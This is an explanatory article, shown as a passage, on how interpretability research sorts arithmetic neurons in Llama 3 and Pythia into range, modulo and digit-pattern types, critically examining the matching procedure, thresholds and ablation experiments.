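# Sorting arithmetic neurons in language models into types

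## How a language model answers a short sum, and what a neuron contributes

Arithmetic neurons are units inside a language model that respond to number patterns in a prompt such as "226-68=" and help raise the probability of the right answer. They are a subject of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained neural network gets from input to output. Researchers have found that a small share of a model's neurons do most of the computation for short sums, and that many of these neurons respond to patterns a person can describe, such as results between 150 and 180, even numbers, or numbers ending in 8. Several studies sort the neurons into types by these patterns. Others describe the same computation as a handful of waves, with numbers lying on circles or on a helix.

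### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs the probability that each token in that vocabulary comes next. In Meta's Llama 3 models, every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token. The prompt "226-68=" is four tokens long (226, the minus sign, 68, the equals sign), and the answer, 158, is a fifth that the model has to produce in one step. The model must therefore have the answer ready at the equals sign, and researchers need to track the probability of only one token. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, chose three Llama 3 models for this reason. The first LLaMA models split numbers into digits, so Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, had to restrict their tests of LLaMA 7B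 to single-digit results.

Column subtraction, the method children learn at school, needs separate digits, but a model that receives 226 as one token never gets them separately. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) study Llama 3 8B, using "226-68=" as their running example. They warn that the same analysis might give different results for a model with single-digit tokens.

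At each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B. The model's 32 layers do not overwrite this vector. Each one adds two things to it:

$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

Here $h_t^{(l)}$ is the state at position $t$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention part, and $m$ is the contribution of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer). The running sum is called the residual stream. Only attention moves information between positions, and each layer has several attention heads that do this. An MLP works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the equals sign by an output matrix to give every token a score, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

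In the sum "226 − 68 =", the model's state at the equals sign initially contains no information about either number. Attention has to bring that information over, and something then has to compute 158 from it.

### What one neuron adds

An MLP consists of neurons, about 14,000 per layer in Llama 3 8B. Leaving out constant terms, its output is a plain sum over them:

$$m = \sum_n z_n \mathbf{v}_n, \qquad z_n = \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_n)$$

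The vector $\mathbf{x}$ is the incoming state, $\mathbf{k}_n$ is the neuron's input weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The neuron's activation, $z_n$, measures how well the incoming state matches $\mathbf{k}_n$. The output vector $\mathbf{v}_n$ is the same for every prompt, so a neuron can only change how much of that vector it adds. In Llama 3, the activation is a product of two such matches, one of which acts as a gate, but the sum has the same form.

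In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading this equation as a memory, in which the input weights are a key that detects a pattern in the text and the output vector is a value that promotes tokens likely to follow that pattern. They tested this on 160 neurons sampled from the 65,536 in a 16-layer model. For each one, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most and asked graduate students to find patterns that recurred at least three times. The students found a pattern for every neuron in the sample. One neuron in layer 13 responded to text that breaks off in the middle of a time range, such as "from 11:00 am to".

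The evidence for the values is weaker. In layers 1 to 10, the token that a neuron's output vector promoted most almost never matched the actual next token in the example that activated the neuron most strongly. From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5% of neurons, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority. Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons, which suggests that a single neuron shifts the prediction slightly but rarely determines it.

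In the key experiment, the students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, and only one student looked at each neuron. This matters for sorting neurons, because it was normal for a neuron to have several descriptions and nobody checked whether a second student would have written the same ones. The key-value interpretation is still in use despite this. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares neurons in this form with sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of units from a model's activations, and finds the neurons nearly as easy to interpret.

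Nikankin and colleagues applied the idea to numbers, proposing that keys detect numerical patterns and values promote plausible answers. Their main example is neuron 12439 in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B, which activates strongly on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Its output vector promotes the number tokens in that range. For "226-68=", it promotes 158 but also promotes 163 about as much, so other neurons have to narrow the range.

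### How to read an activation map

To plot a neuron's pattern for one operator, researchers run the model on every pair of operands, from 0 to 300 in the Llama 3 work, and colour each cell of a grid by the neuron's activation at the equals sign. The first operand is on the vertical axis and the second is on the horizontal axis, so "226-68=" is the cell 226 up and 68 across. Subtraction fills only half of the grid because Nikankin and colleagues leave out negative answers.

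A horizontal band means that the neuron's activation depends only on the first operand. For example, the neuron might activate whenever the first operand is between 0 and 50, whatever the second is. A vertical band means that activation depends only on the second operand, and a diagonal band means that it depends on the result. In subtraction problems, the cells for 226-68, 227-69 and 228-70 all give 158 and lie on a line that rises to the right, so neuron 12439 appears as a broad rising stripe. In addition problems, cells with equal sums lie on lines that fall to the right.

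Thin lines at regular intervals indicate that a neuron responds to remainders or digits. A neuron that responds to second operands ending in 8 produces vertical lines at 8, 18, 28 and so on, including one at 68. If a neuron responds to both operands in this way, the lines cross to form a lattice. For example, neuron 1463 in layer 17 responds in additions to operands that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Repeating diagonal lines appear when a neuron responds to remainders of the result. Neuron 1647 in layer 29 responds to differences divisible by 8, and the tokens its output vector promotes most (192, 384, 288 and 576) are also multiples of 8. This is one of the clearest matches between key and value in these studies.

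### Tools for testing what a part does

A map shows when a neuron is active, but not whether the model's answer depends on it. To test that, researchers intervene on the computation.

In activation patching they run the model on a second prompt, such as "21+17=", and save the activation of one component. They then run "226-68=" with that saved activation in place of the original and check whether probability moves from 158 towards 38. Stolfo and colleagues and Nikankin and colleagues score the shift in essentially the same way, with $P$ for probabilities before the patch and $P^*$ for probabilities after it:

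$$E=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(38)-P(38)}{P(38)}+\frac{P(158)-P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right]$$

If the patch doubles the probability of 38 and halves that of 158, both terms equal 1, and so does $E$. Relative changes can overstate a component's importance. For example, a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand makes the first term 99 without changing the model's answer. Stolfo and colleagues checked for this using log probabilities, and Nikankin and colleagues using logits. In both cases, the important components stayed the same.

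Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many arithmetic prompts, which keeps what is common to all sums and removes what is specific to 226 and 68. Mean ablation usually disrupts the model less, because later layers may never receive a zero from that neuron in normal use.

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance survives when researchers mean-ablate everything outside a chosen set of components, a circuit $c$. Nikankin and colleagues take the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, written $NL$, and compute

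$$F(c)=\frac{NL(c)-NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M)-NL(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. Their circuit for Llama 3 8B scores 0.96 on average over the four operators. That is not 96% accuracy. If 158 has a logit just below that of 157, the score is close to 1 and the model's answer is wrong.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read something, here the answer, from the model's state at one layer and one position. In Llama 3 8B, probes recover the answer with high accuracy only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 on. This shows that the state contains the information, but it doesn't show whether later layers use it.

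The logit lens needs no training. In *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) applied the output matrix, which a model normally uses after its last layer, to the model's intermediate states, turning each into a ranking of tokens. Nikankin and colleagues applied the same method to a single neuron's output vector to find which numbers neuron 12439 promotes. The lens has two known faults. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it fails to give plausible predictions on some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo, and that layers may represent the same feature differently. The second fault, which is worse for arithmetic, is that a component can strongly promote the correct answer under the lens without affecting what the model answers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers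 in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes a late MLP in an arithmetic circuit that adds 15.67 to the correct answer's logit on average, against -0.16 for a random direction, yet is causally redundant.

### The route from operands to answer

Stolfo and colleagues used patching to trace where the answer comes from, mainly in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They asked short questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" and patched every attention block and every MLP at every position. Large effects appeared in a few places: the first MLP at the two operands, and attention in layers 11 to 18 and MLPs around layer 20 at the last position.

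A large effect at a late MLP could mean that it carries the answer or that it carries the operands. Patching between sums with the same result, such as 25+7 and 14+18, separates the two. Only the operands differ, so a component that carries operands should keep its effect and one that carries the answer should lose it. Attention kept its effect. The late MLPs' share of the total effect of all MLPs, measured at the last position and on a logarithmic scale, fell from 40.2% to 4.4% when the result was held fixed. Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA with extra arithmetic training showed a similar drop.

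The models rely less on this route for other tasks, even when the prompt ends in a number. The late MLPs' share was 8.7% for retrieving a number from the prompt ("Paul has...") and 4.2% for recalling facts such as capital cities. Stolfo and colleagues also compared the 400 most important units in layer 19 across tasks. Sums in digits and sums in words shared half of these units, while sums and facts shared no more than expected by chance. These units are single coordinates of the MLP's output rather than neurons as defined by the equation above, so the overlap gives little information about individual neurons.

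Later work on Llama 3 8B identifies the route more precisely. MLP neurons in the first layer add simple features to each number token. Nikankin and colleagues found one neuron that activates for numbers above 100 and another for numbers ending in 8. Three attention heads then copy the parts of the prompt to the equals sign. A head in layer 2 copies the operator, one in layer 15 copies the second operand, and one in layer 16 copies the first.

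Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, arrived at the same layers by a different method. They replaced each token's state with its average over prompts that have other operands, so that no position could receive information about the numbers at other positions. On sums of three numbers, Llama 3 8B still worked with this change in its first 15 layers, and after that it needed only two layers of attention from the last position. With these restrictions, it still got 99.5% of the sums that the full model gets right. (The paper also calls this figure faithfulness, but it is a share of correct answers and not comparable with the 0.96 above.) The same arrangement did less well on two-number problems, with 85.4% for addition and 71.0% for multiplication, so it does not fully explain how the model handles every operator. Since the averages kept the operator fixed, the result is also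 compatible with a head that copies the minus sign as early as layer 2.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, tested whether the model still needs attention after the operands arrive, using three-digit additions. Switching off attention from layer 18 onward left accuracy at 99.9% or more, while switching it off from layer 17 onward reduced accuracy to about zero. Yan counts layers from one and Nikankin and colleagues count from zero, so Yan's layer 17 is their layer 16, which contains the head that copies the first operand. Estimates from three methods of where the operands arrive differ by at most one layer, which is unusually good agreement for this field.

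The logit lens gives less clear results. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) applied it to GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers, and found that operands appeared after attention blocks but never after MLPs. The correct answer to larger sums rose in the ranking only around layers 35 to 40. In 64% of cases, just one of the two operands appeared, so Baeumel and colleagues conjecture that the model treats one number as an argument and transforms the other. They may be right, but the lens shows only what aligns with the output vocabulary, so it would miss a second operand represented in another form.

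After layer 16, the rest of the subtraction happens at one position, in MLPs, whose outputs are sums of contributions from individual neurons. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for high faithfulness. It is less clear how to describe those neurons. The broad stripe on the map of neuron 12439 can be read as a category, "results from 150 to 180", or as one crest of a slow wave that peaks there. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their types by what people can identify. If the types are properties of the network, another observer using another method should find the same boundaries, and switching off a type should damage the sums it covers and leave the others mostly alone. The boundaries should shift with the method if the types exist only in the observer's description.

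## Llama 3 8B: sorting neurons into range, modulo and digit-pattern types

Neuron 12439 is one of a few thousand neurons that matter for short sums. To describe the rest, Nikankin and colleagues wrote a catalogue of number patterns and a program that compares every important neuron with every pattern. Their paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and several later studies of arithmetic neurons reuse or adapt the program.

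### Choosing 3,200 neurons for each operator

Nikankin and colleagues selected neurons from layers 16 to 31, where a probe can decode the answer at the equals sign. For each operator, they patched one neuron at a time on 100 prompts, averaged the effect $E$ over the prompts, and kept the 200 neurons with the highest average in each layer. This gave 3,200 neurons per operator, out of about 229,000 in the 16 layers. They used only prompts that the model answers correctly. This excludes few prompts, because with operands up to 300, Llama 3 8B gets 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of whole-number divisions and 84% of multiplications right.

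The finding that 1.5% of neurons are enough for high faithfulness applies only to the second half of the network, because the experiment left the earlier layers intact. The circuit also needs its attention heads, six for addition, subtraction and division and 20 for multiplication.

Independent evidence supports working with hidden units here. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They found that circuits built from MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from coordinates of the MLP's output, the kind of unit that Stolfo and colleagues compared across tasks.

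The selection rule affects which neurons end up in the catalogue. It takes 200 neurons from each layer, however little that layer contributes. For addition, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, instead ranked neurons across all 16 layers together and kept only 320. Averaging also favours neurons that matter on many prompts. Only one addition in 301 has two equal operands, so a random sample of 100 usually contains none, and a neuron that matters only for such sums is unlikely to be selected.

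### Four operators, four lists

Nikankin and colleagues rank the neurons separately for each operator. To compare two lists, they divide the number of neurons that appear on both by the number that appear on at least one. The overlap is 55.8% for addition and subtraction, 55.8% for multiplication and division, and 52.3% to 53.3% for the other pairs. The average is 54%.

The operators share most of their important neurons. Two lists of 3,200 with an overlap of 54% on this measure have about 2,240 neurons in common, or 70% of each list, whereas two random selections would have about 45 in common. The paper puts the share of neurons unique to each operator at roughly 45%, but these overlaps limit it to less than 30%.

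Even so, the authors treat the four lists as four circuits and run the sorting program once per operator. A neuron on several lists gets a separate set of labels for each list.

### Direct and indirect heuristics

In this work, a heuristic is a rule of the form "if the numbers fit this pattern, promote these tokens". In a direct heuristic, the neuron's activation depends on both operands and its output vector promotes the matching answers, as with neuron 12439. In an indirect heuristic, the activation depends on one operand and the output vector often carries information for later layers instead of answer tokens. For example, neuron 360 in layer 16 responds to subtractions whose second operand ends in 8. The number tokens it promotes most are 369, 271, 761, 762 and 522, which have no obvious connection to 8 or each other.

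The authors infer the role of indirect neurons from these vectors and do not trace a signal from one neuron to the next. Their published examples, 16 neurons with four drawn at random for each operator, do fit this inference. The five neurons with labels only for operands are all in layer 16 or 17, and ten of the 11 with a label for the result are in layer 21 or later.

Some neurons don't fit either description. Neuron 1463, the one with the lattice for remainders of 2 after division by 5, depends on both operands, as a direct neuron would. But nine of its ten strongest tokens end in 2, such as 542, 792 and 372, whereas a direct neuron with this lattice should promote sums ending in 4 or 9. It seems to pass on a property of the operands, while other neurons compute the sum.

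### The five types

Nikankin and colleagues found their types by looking at activation maps. Most types have parameters, and filling them in gives a template, a specific pattern such as "result between 150 and 180". The program matches neurons with templates, which determine the neurons' types.

A **range** neuron responds to values between $a$ and $b$. For addition, subtraction and multiplication, the length $b-a$ is 10, 30, 50 or 100. For division it is 2, 10 or 100, because whole-number division gives mostly small results (about half of the division prompts have the answer 0). The paper spaces the starting points one third of the length apart, rounded down, with a minimum of 10, so a new range starts every 10 numbers for lengths 10 and 30, every 16 for length 50 and every 33 for length 100.

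Some of the published labels don't follow this rule. "Results from 250 to 300" would have to start at a multiple of 16, and the division label "results from 4 to 6" at a multiple of 10, but 250 and 4 are not such multiples. The program probably uses a finer spacing than the paper gives. Either way, the boundaries come from a grid, and the authors point out that a neuron responding to second operands from 105 to 205 would get the label "100 to 200".

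**Modulo.** The neuron responds to values that leave a remainder $m$ when divided by $n$, where $n$ is 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13 or 15. Counting every possible remainder gives 83 combinations of $n$ and $m$. The list excludes 12, 14 and everything from 16 upwards because no neuron matched them. It also excludes 10 and 100, because the remainders are the last digit and the last two digits, which the digit-pattern type already covers. The border between the two types is partly a convention, since a neuron that responds to numbers ending in 8 could equally well count as a modulo neuron with $n=10$.

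A **digit-pattern** neuron responds to values with particular digits in particular places. Numbers are padded with zeros to three digits, and a dot stands for any digit. The pattern 1.2 covers 102, 112, 122 and so on up to 192, while ..8 covers every number that ends in 8. This notation allows 30 patterns that fix one digit, 300 that fix two and 1,000 that fix all three. A pattern with three fixed digits, such as 005, matches only one number.

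Digit patterns can also coincide with ranges. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron in layer 23 that responds to results from 900 to 999, which are exactly the three-digit results whose hundreds digit is 9.

Range, modulo and digit-pattern templates can each apply to an operand or to the result. Naganna and colleagues, who follow the original implementation, also list templates that restrict both operands at once, and a template of this kind fits neuron 1463.

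**Identical-operands** neurons respond when the two operands are equal. This type has no parameters. The tokens these neurons promote depend on the operator. In subtraction, some of them promote 0.

A **multi-result** neuron promotes two to four unrelated results, for example 4, 5 and 7. This type exists only for division, and it is the only type whose templates come from the neuron being tested. The program looks at the prompts whose answers the neuron promotes most, searches for a small set of results that accounts for enough of them, and assigns the label if it finds one. Because the program fits the template to the neuron, a match is weaker evidence of a real pattern than a match to a fixed range.

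### The matching procedure

For each combination of neuron, template and operator, the program goes through the following steps:

1. It computes the neuron's activation map, $A(x,y)$.
2. If the template concerns the result, it applies the logit lens to the neuron's output vector to get a logit $\ell(r)$ for every number token $r$. It then multiplies each cell of the map by the logit of that cell's correct answer:
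$$C(x,y)=A(x,y)\cdot \ell(x\circ y)$$
where $\circ$ is the operator. If the template concerns an operand, it uses $A$ unchanged.
3. It lists all the prompts that fit the template. Call this list $T$ and its length $k$.
4. It lists the $k$ prompts with the highest values on the map from step 2. Call this list $N_k$.
5. It computes the matching score, which is the share of prompts that appear on both lists:
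$$s=\frac{|T\cap N_k|}{k}$$

If the score is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the template as a label.

The multiplication in step 2 estimates how much the neuron raises the correct answer's logit on each prompt. Without it, a neuron that responds strongly to results between 150 and 180 but promotes quite different tokens could be mistaken for a direct heuristic, because its activation map has a clear stripe. The multiplication also handles negative activations, which are possible in Llama 3. A neuron with a negative activation subtracts its output vector. If that vector lowers the logit of 158, subtracting it raises the logit, and the product of the two negative numbers is positive.

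Since both lists have $k$ entries, a score of 0.6 means that the neuron's strongest prompts include 60% of the prompts that fit the template, and that the other 40% of its strongest prompts don't fit it. The score depends only on how the prompts rank, so a neuron that switches on sharply at 150 and off at 180 can get the same score as one whose activation rises gently to a peak at 165 and then falls. A high score is therefore not evidence that the neuron responds to the range as a category with sharp edges.

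There are no ground-truth labels for neuron types, so the authors had to choose the threshold by judgement. A lower threshold gives more false matches, while a higher one misses more real ones. They estimated both errors by hand and chose 0.6 as the best compromise, but they don't report how many neurons they inspected or how many false matches they found. The same threshold is also much easier to reach for some templates than for others. For example, a neuron with no pattern would score about 0.5 on "first operand is even".

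The published steps seem to omit at least one condition that excludes some matches. For division, one of the labels is "result between 0 and 100". Of the 90,300 possible divisions with operands up to 300, all but 299 have a result in that range. Any neuron's list of strongest prompts would consist almost entirely of such divisions, so every neuron should match this label. Yet the paper shows a division neuron, number 11020 in layer 20, that matched nothing.

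### Neuron 9208 in layer 31, worked by hand

Neuron 9208 in layer 31 shows that one neuron can have several labels. For addition, its ten strongest tokens are the numbers from 250 to 259. Nikankin and colleagues give it three labels: results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300, and results with 5 as their tens digit (.5. in their notation).

With operands from 0 to 300 there are 90,601 additions. A sum $s$ up to 300 can arise in $s+1$ ways and a larger one in $601-s$ ways, which is enough to work out the length of each template's list:

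| Template for the sum | Prompts that fit ($k$) | Matches needed for a score of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 240 to 270 | 7,936 | 4,762 |
| 250 to 300 | 14,076 | 8,446 |
| Tens digit 5 | 9,060 | 5,436 |

Suppose the neuron has a single stripe on its map, strongest at a sum of 255 and weakening symmetrically on either side. Its 7,936 strongest prompts are exactly the additions with sums from 240 to 270, so it scores 1.0 on the first template. Its 14,076 strongest prompts have sums from about 228 to 282. About 63% of these have sums between 250 and 300, so the neuron also passes on the second template, even though its peak is near the bottom of that range. By the same calculation, it would also pass for 230 to 260 and for 250 to 280. The paper doesn't list those two ranges, but it describes its lists of labels as incomplete.

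A single stripe would not get the third label. For example, a stripe covering sums in the 250s contains only 2,555 additions, which gives a score of 0.28 for the tens digit.

The real neuron did get that label, so it must have more than one stripe. To reach 5,436 matches, it needs at least 2,881 prompts with sums in the other fifties. The 50s, 450s and 550s contain only 2,485 prompts in total, so some must come from the 150s or the 350s. A broad peak near 255 with weaker peaks about a hundred away on either side would fit all three labels. The weaker peaks don't show up in the list of strongest tokens or in the two range labels.

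### Several labels on one neuron

The program tests each template independently, so it puts no limit on the number of labels. These are some of the other examples that Nikankin and colleagues publish:

| Layer and neuron | Operator | Some of the strongest tokens | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31, 2919 | Addition | 164, 163, 464, 363 | Result .6.; result .64 |
| 16, 10226 | Addition | 922, 169, 322, 258 | First operand 0 to 50; first operand 0 to 100; second operand 0 to 100 |
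| 30, 8806 | Subtraction | 0, 000, 00, 006 | Identical operands; result 000 |
| 30, 9988 | Multiplication | 585, 936, 546, 637 | Both operands and the result divisible by 13 |
| 21, 12521 | Multiplication | 170, 162, 171, 169 | Result 150 to 180; result even |
| 24, 9306 | Division | 8, 446, 770, 7 | Result 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

A neuron can have two labels and still do only one thing. The two labels for neuron 8806 describe the same prompts, because a subtraction gives 0 exactly when its operands are equal, but the program counts them as two types. The labels for neuron 9988 are linked because a product is divisible by 13 whenever one of its factors is. All ten of this neuron's strongest tokens are multiples of 13.

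Neuron 2919's ten strongest tokens all end in 63 or 64. The catalogue has no template for this pattern, so the program assigns one that is too broad (.6.) and one that is too narrow (.64).

The two labels of neuron 12521 describe separate properties, but the second, for even results, has little support. Four of the neuron's ten strongest tokens are odd (171, 169, 17 and 785), and about three quarters of all products are even anyway. A published label of neuron 8084 in layer 31, a multiplication neuron, seems to conflict with the neuron's output. The label is for results ending in 5, but the ten strongest tokens all end in 0. The neuron's other result label, for multiples of 5, fits much better.

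Results from Naganna and colleagues give an idea of how common multiple labels are. They ran the classifier, with the same threshold, on the 784 neurons of Llama 3 8B that were important for addition in symbols, in word problems and in code. For the symbolic prompts, their table has 2,304 entries. These must count matching templates rather than neurons, because 808 of them are for digit patterns of the result, which is more than the number of neurons. The next largest groups are remainders of the result, with 596 entries, and ranges of the result, with 387. Only 594 of the neurons got any label, so each of those matched nearly four templates on average. No neuron matched the identical-operands type on these prompts.

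### How many neurons match

Nikankin and colleagues report that 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator match at least one template, which leaves nearly 300 per operator without a label. They inspected neurons from this remainder and could not clearly identify any patterns. They show one of these neurons for each operator and suggest that such neurons may also implement heuristics, but ones that people don't recognise.

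One of them, subtraction neuron 12469 in layer 19, does seem to have a pattern. It promotes 344, 3, 444, 509, 4, 456, 445, 2, 333 and 5. Seven of these ten tokens contain only the digits 3, 4 and 5. The neuron might respond to a number's leading digit regardless of the number's length. No single template in the catalogue could capture that, because padding with zeros puts the leading digits of "4" and "444" in different places.

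The program labels a smaller share of neurons in the other studies that used it. Among the neurons that Naganna and colleagues found important in all three formats, it labelled 76% for addition, 95% for subtraction, 100% for multiplication and 55% for division, or 81% overall. The original study used a different set of neurons, so the lower total doesn't contradict the 91%. The 100% for multiplication may come partly from the template "result is even", which multiplication neurons match very easily.

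Du and colleagues got a far lower figure. They applied the matching rule to their 320 addition neurons, using only templates for a single digit of the result, and 66 neurons (about 20%) matched. They take this as a sign that the prompts that activate a neuron most strongly give an incomplete picture of what it does. Their smaller catalogue must explain much of the gap, since it left out ranges, remainders, operand templates and patterns with two fixed digits. But they also trained a linear classifier on the activations of all 320 neurons together, and it identified each digit of the result with over 90% accuracy. The group's activations therefore contain information about the digits, even though most of the neurons don't match a digit template individually.

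The most useful missing check is a control that runs the classifier on random neurons. If it also labelled, say, 60% of neurons that play no part in arithmetic, 91% would be much less impressive. Nikankin and colleagues report no such control. Naganna and colleagues use random neurons as a control when they ablate and patch, but not when they classify.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) adapts the procedure to a task in which a model tracks a changing state. It also multiplies activations by logits, then takes the 60 strongest input pairs and compares them with the pairs that lead to each state. A neuron gets a label if its F1 score, which combines missed and false matches, reaches 0.2. A randomly activated neuron is expected to score 0.017, so the threshold is about 12 times the chance level. This baseline doesn't apply to the arithmetic catalogue,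 because some templates there cover a single number and others cover half of all prompts or more.

Nikankin and colleagues name human bias as a limitation of their types. They write that researchers often impose their own abstractions on a model, and they propose developing a method that would find the abstractions without this bias. The bias also affects how to interpret the 91%. They studied the maps of the important neurons, named the patterns they saw, dropped the moduli that matched nothing, and then ran the program on the same neurons. The 91% therefore shows that types made for these neurons describe most of them, at a threshold that allows four prompts in ten to fall outside the pattern.

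## Llama 3 and Pythia: switching off and steering whole types

Two groups of researchers tested whether a model depends on its labelled neurons by changing the activations of many neurons at once. Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons with a given label and counted how many sums the model then got wrong. Du and colleagues tried the harder task of pushing the model from the right answer to a particular wrong one.

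### Switching off one template at a time

For each template they tested, Nikankin and colleagues set the activations of all matching neurons to zero. They then ran Llama 3 8B on 200 problems it had solved before, 100 that fit the template and 100 that didn't. For example, "226-68=" fits "first operand is even" but not "first operand is odd". The table shows the share of problems the model still solved, averaged over about 35 templates for division and between 55 and 90 for each of the other operators.

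| Operator | Sums that fit | Sums that don't fit | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% | 30 |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% | 24 |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% | 9 |
| Division | 78% | 91% | 13 |

The paper summarises this as an average fall of 29 points, from 95% accuracy, on the sums that fit. But 95% is the model's accuracy on all prompts, including those it got wrong. The model had already solved all of the sums tested here, so the starting point should be 100%. From that starting point, accuracy averaged over the four operators falls by 30.5 points on sums that fit and by 11.5 on sums that don't, so about 19 points of the fall are specific to the template.

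The authors give two reasons why accuracy doesn't fall further. First, many neurons miss some of the sums that fit their template, as the threshold of 0.6 allows. Second, each sum fits several templates. If the neurons for "result between 150 and 180" are off, those for even results and for results ending in 8 can still promote 158.

Overlapping labels may also explain some of the damage to sums that don't fit the type being switched off. Switching off "result between 240 and 270" removes neuron 9208, which is also labeled for results with 5 as their tens digit, so the model might also do worse on a sum like 100+57, which equals 157. The small difference for multiplication may come partly from "result is even", which multiplication neurons can match without having much to do with even numbers.

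The experiment rules out the possibility that these neurons are active but have no effect on the answer, like the late MLP that promotes the right answer under the logit lens but is causally redundant. It is much weaker evidence for the templates. The matching program picked these neurons because they are most active, or contribute most, on the sums that fit their template. Setting a neuron to zero changes the model's state more when its activation is large, so it should impair the model more on those sums under almost any template that the neurons match, including an arbitrary one like "result between 137 and 171".

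Testing sums just outside the template would be more informative. If neuron 12439 responds to 150 to 180 as a category, switching it off should harm performance on sums of 185 no more than on sums of 400. If its activation is instead a slow wave that peaks in that range, performance should drop almost as much on sums of 185 as on sums of 175. The published averages can't distinguish these cases because they group near and distant sums together.

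Using zero as the replacement value could also matter. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. Nikankin and colleagues replace activations with averages when they measure faithfulness, but with zeros here. A neuron's usual activation is probably further from zero on sums that fit its template than on other sums, so part of the 19 points might come from giving later layers an unfamiliar input.

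### Switching off the neurons that fit one sum

In the second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues take a single arithmetic problem and list all the templates it fits, given its operands and correct result. They then set to zero the neurons with the highest matching scores for those templates, up to a fixed number per layer. For "226-68=", the candidates include neuron 12439, for results between 150 and 180, and neuron 360 in layer 16, for second operands ending in 8. Neuron 1647 in layer 29 isn't a candidate, because the result, 158, isn't divisible by 8.

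As a control, the researchers switched off the same number of neurons, chosen at random from templates that the sum doesn't fit. Neuron 1647 could be one of these. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off neurons from templates that the sum does fit. They tested up to 80 neurons per layer in Llama 3 8B and up to 160 in Llama 3 70B. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J showed the same result, though the effect was smaller than in Llama 3 70B.

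This experiment gives better evidence than the first because both groups are the same size and contain only neurons that matter for arithmetic. Removing several types at once also makes it harder for the remaining neurons to compensate, so the larger effect supports the paper's second explanation for the partial fall. Although each label reduces a whole activation map to a short phrase, the labels and the numbers in the prompt are enough to find neurons that the answer depends on.

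The control comparison still favors the labels, because the fitting neurons are those with the highest scores, while the control neurons are drawn at random and many are probably almost inactive on the sum in question. The experiment has no group of neurons chosen without labels, such as those that add most to the logit of 158 on this prompt. If switching off such a group did more damage with fewer neurons, the labels would be only a rough guide to which neurons are active.

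### Why the model still makes mistakes

If Llama 3 8B does arithmetic by combining heuristics, it should be possible to explain its errors in terms of its neurons. Nikankin and colleagues tested two possible explanations on a sample of 50 sums that the model solves and 50 that it doesn't.

Sums answered wrongly had more matching neurons on average than sums answered correctly. This is evidence against the explanation that errors occur because too few neurons match the sum.

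The other possible reason for the errors is that the neurons promote the right answer too weakly. For each sum, the authors multiplied each heuristic neuron's activation by the correct answer's logit in that neuron's output vector, then added up the products. The total was slightly higher for sums the model solves than for sums it gets wrong. They conclude that weak promotion is the main reason for the errors.

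A slight difference between two groups of 50 is not enough to support that conclusion. The total also leaves out the competing answers. A model gets a sum wrong when another token gets a higher logit than the right answer, however strongly the neurons promote the right one. Neuron 12439 promotes 163 about as much as 158, so more neurons like it could help wrong answers as much as the right one. This might be why the errors had more matching neurons. Comparing the total for the correct answer with the total for the model's actual answer would test this directly.

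### Pythia-6.9B at 13 points in training

A model might build up its bag of heuristics from the start, or the heuristics might replace an earlier method. Nikankin and colleagues studied this in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public checkpoints (copies saved during training). They used 13 checkpoints, one every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Step 23,000 is the first at which they considered the model's arithmetic good.

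Even at the end of training, Pythia-6.9B solves only 30% of additions, 27% of multiplications and 4% of subtractions. It solves 75% of divisions, but half of those have the answer 0.

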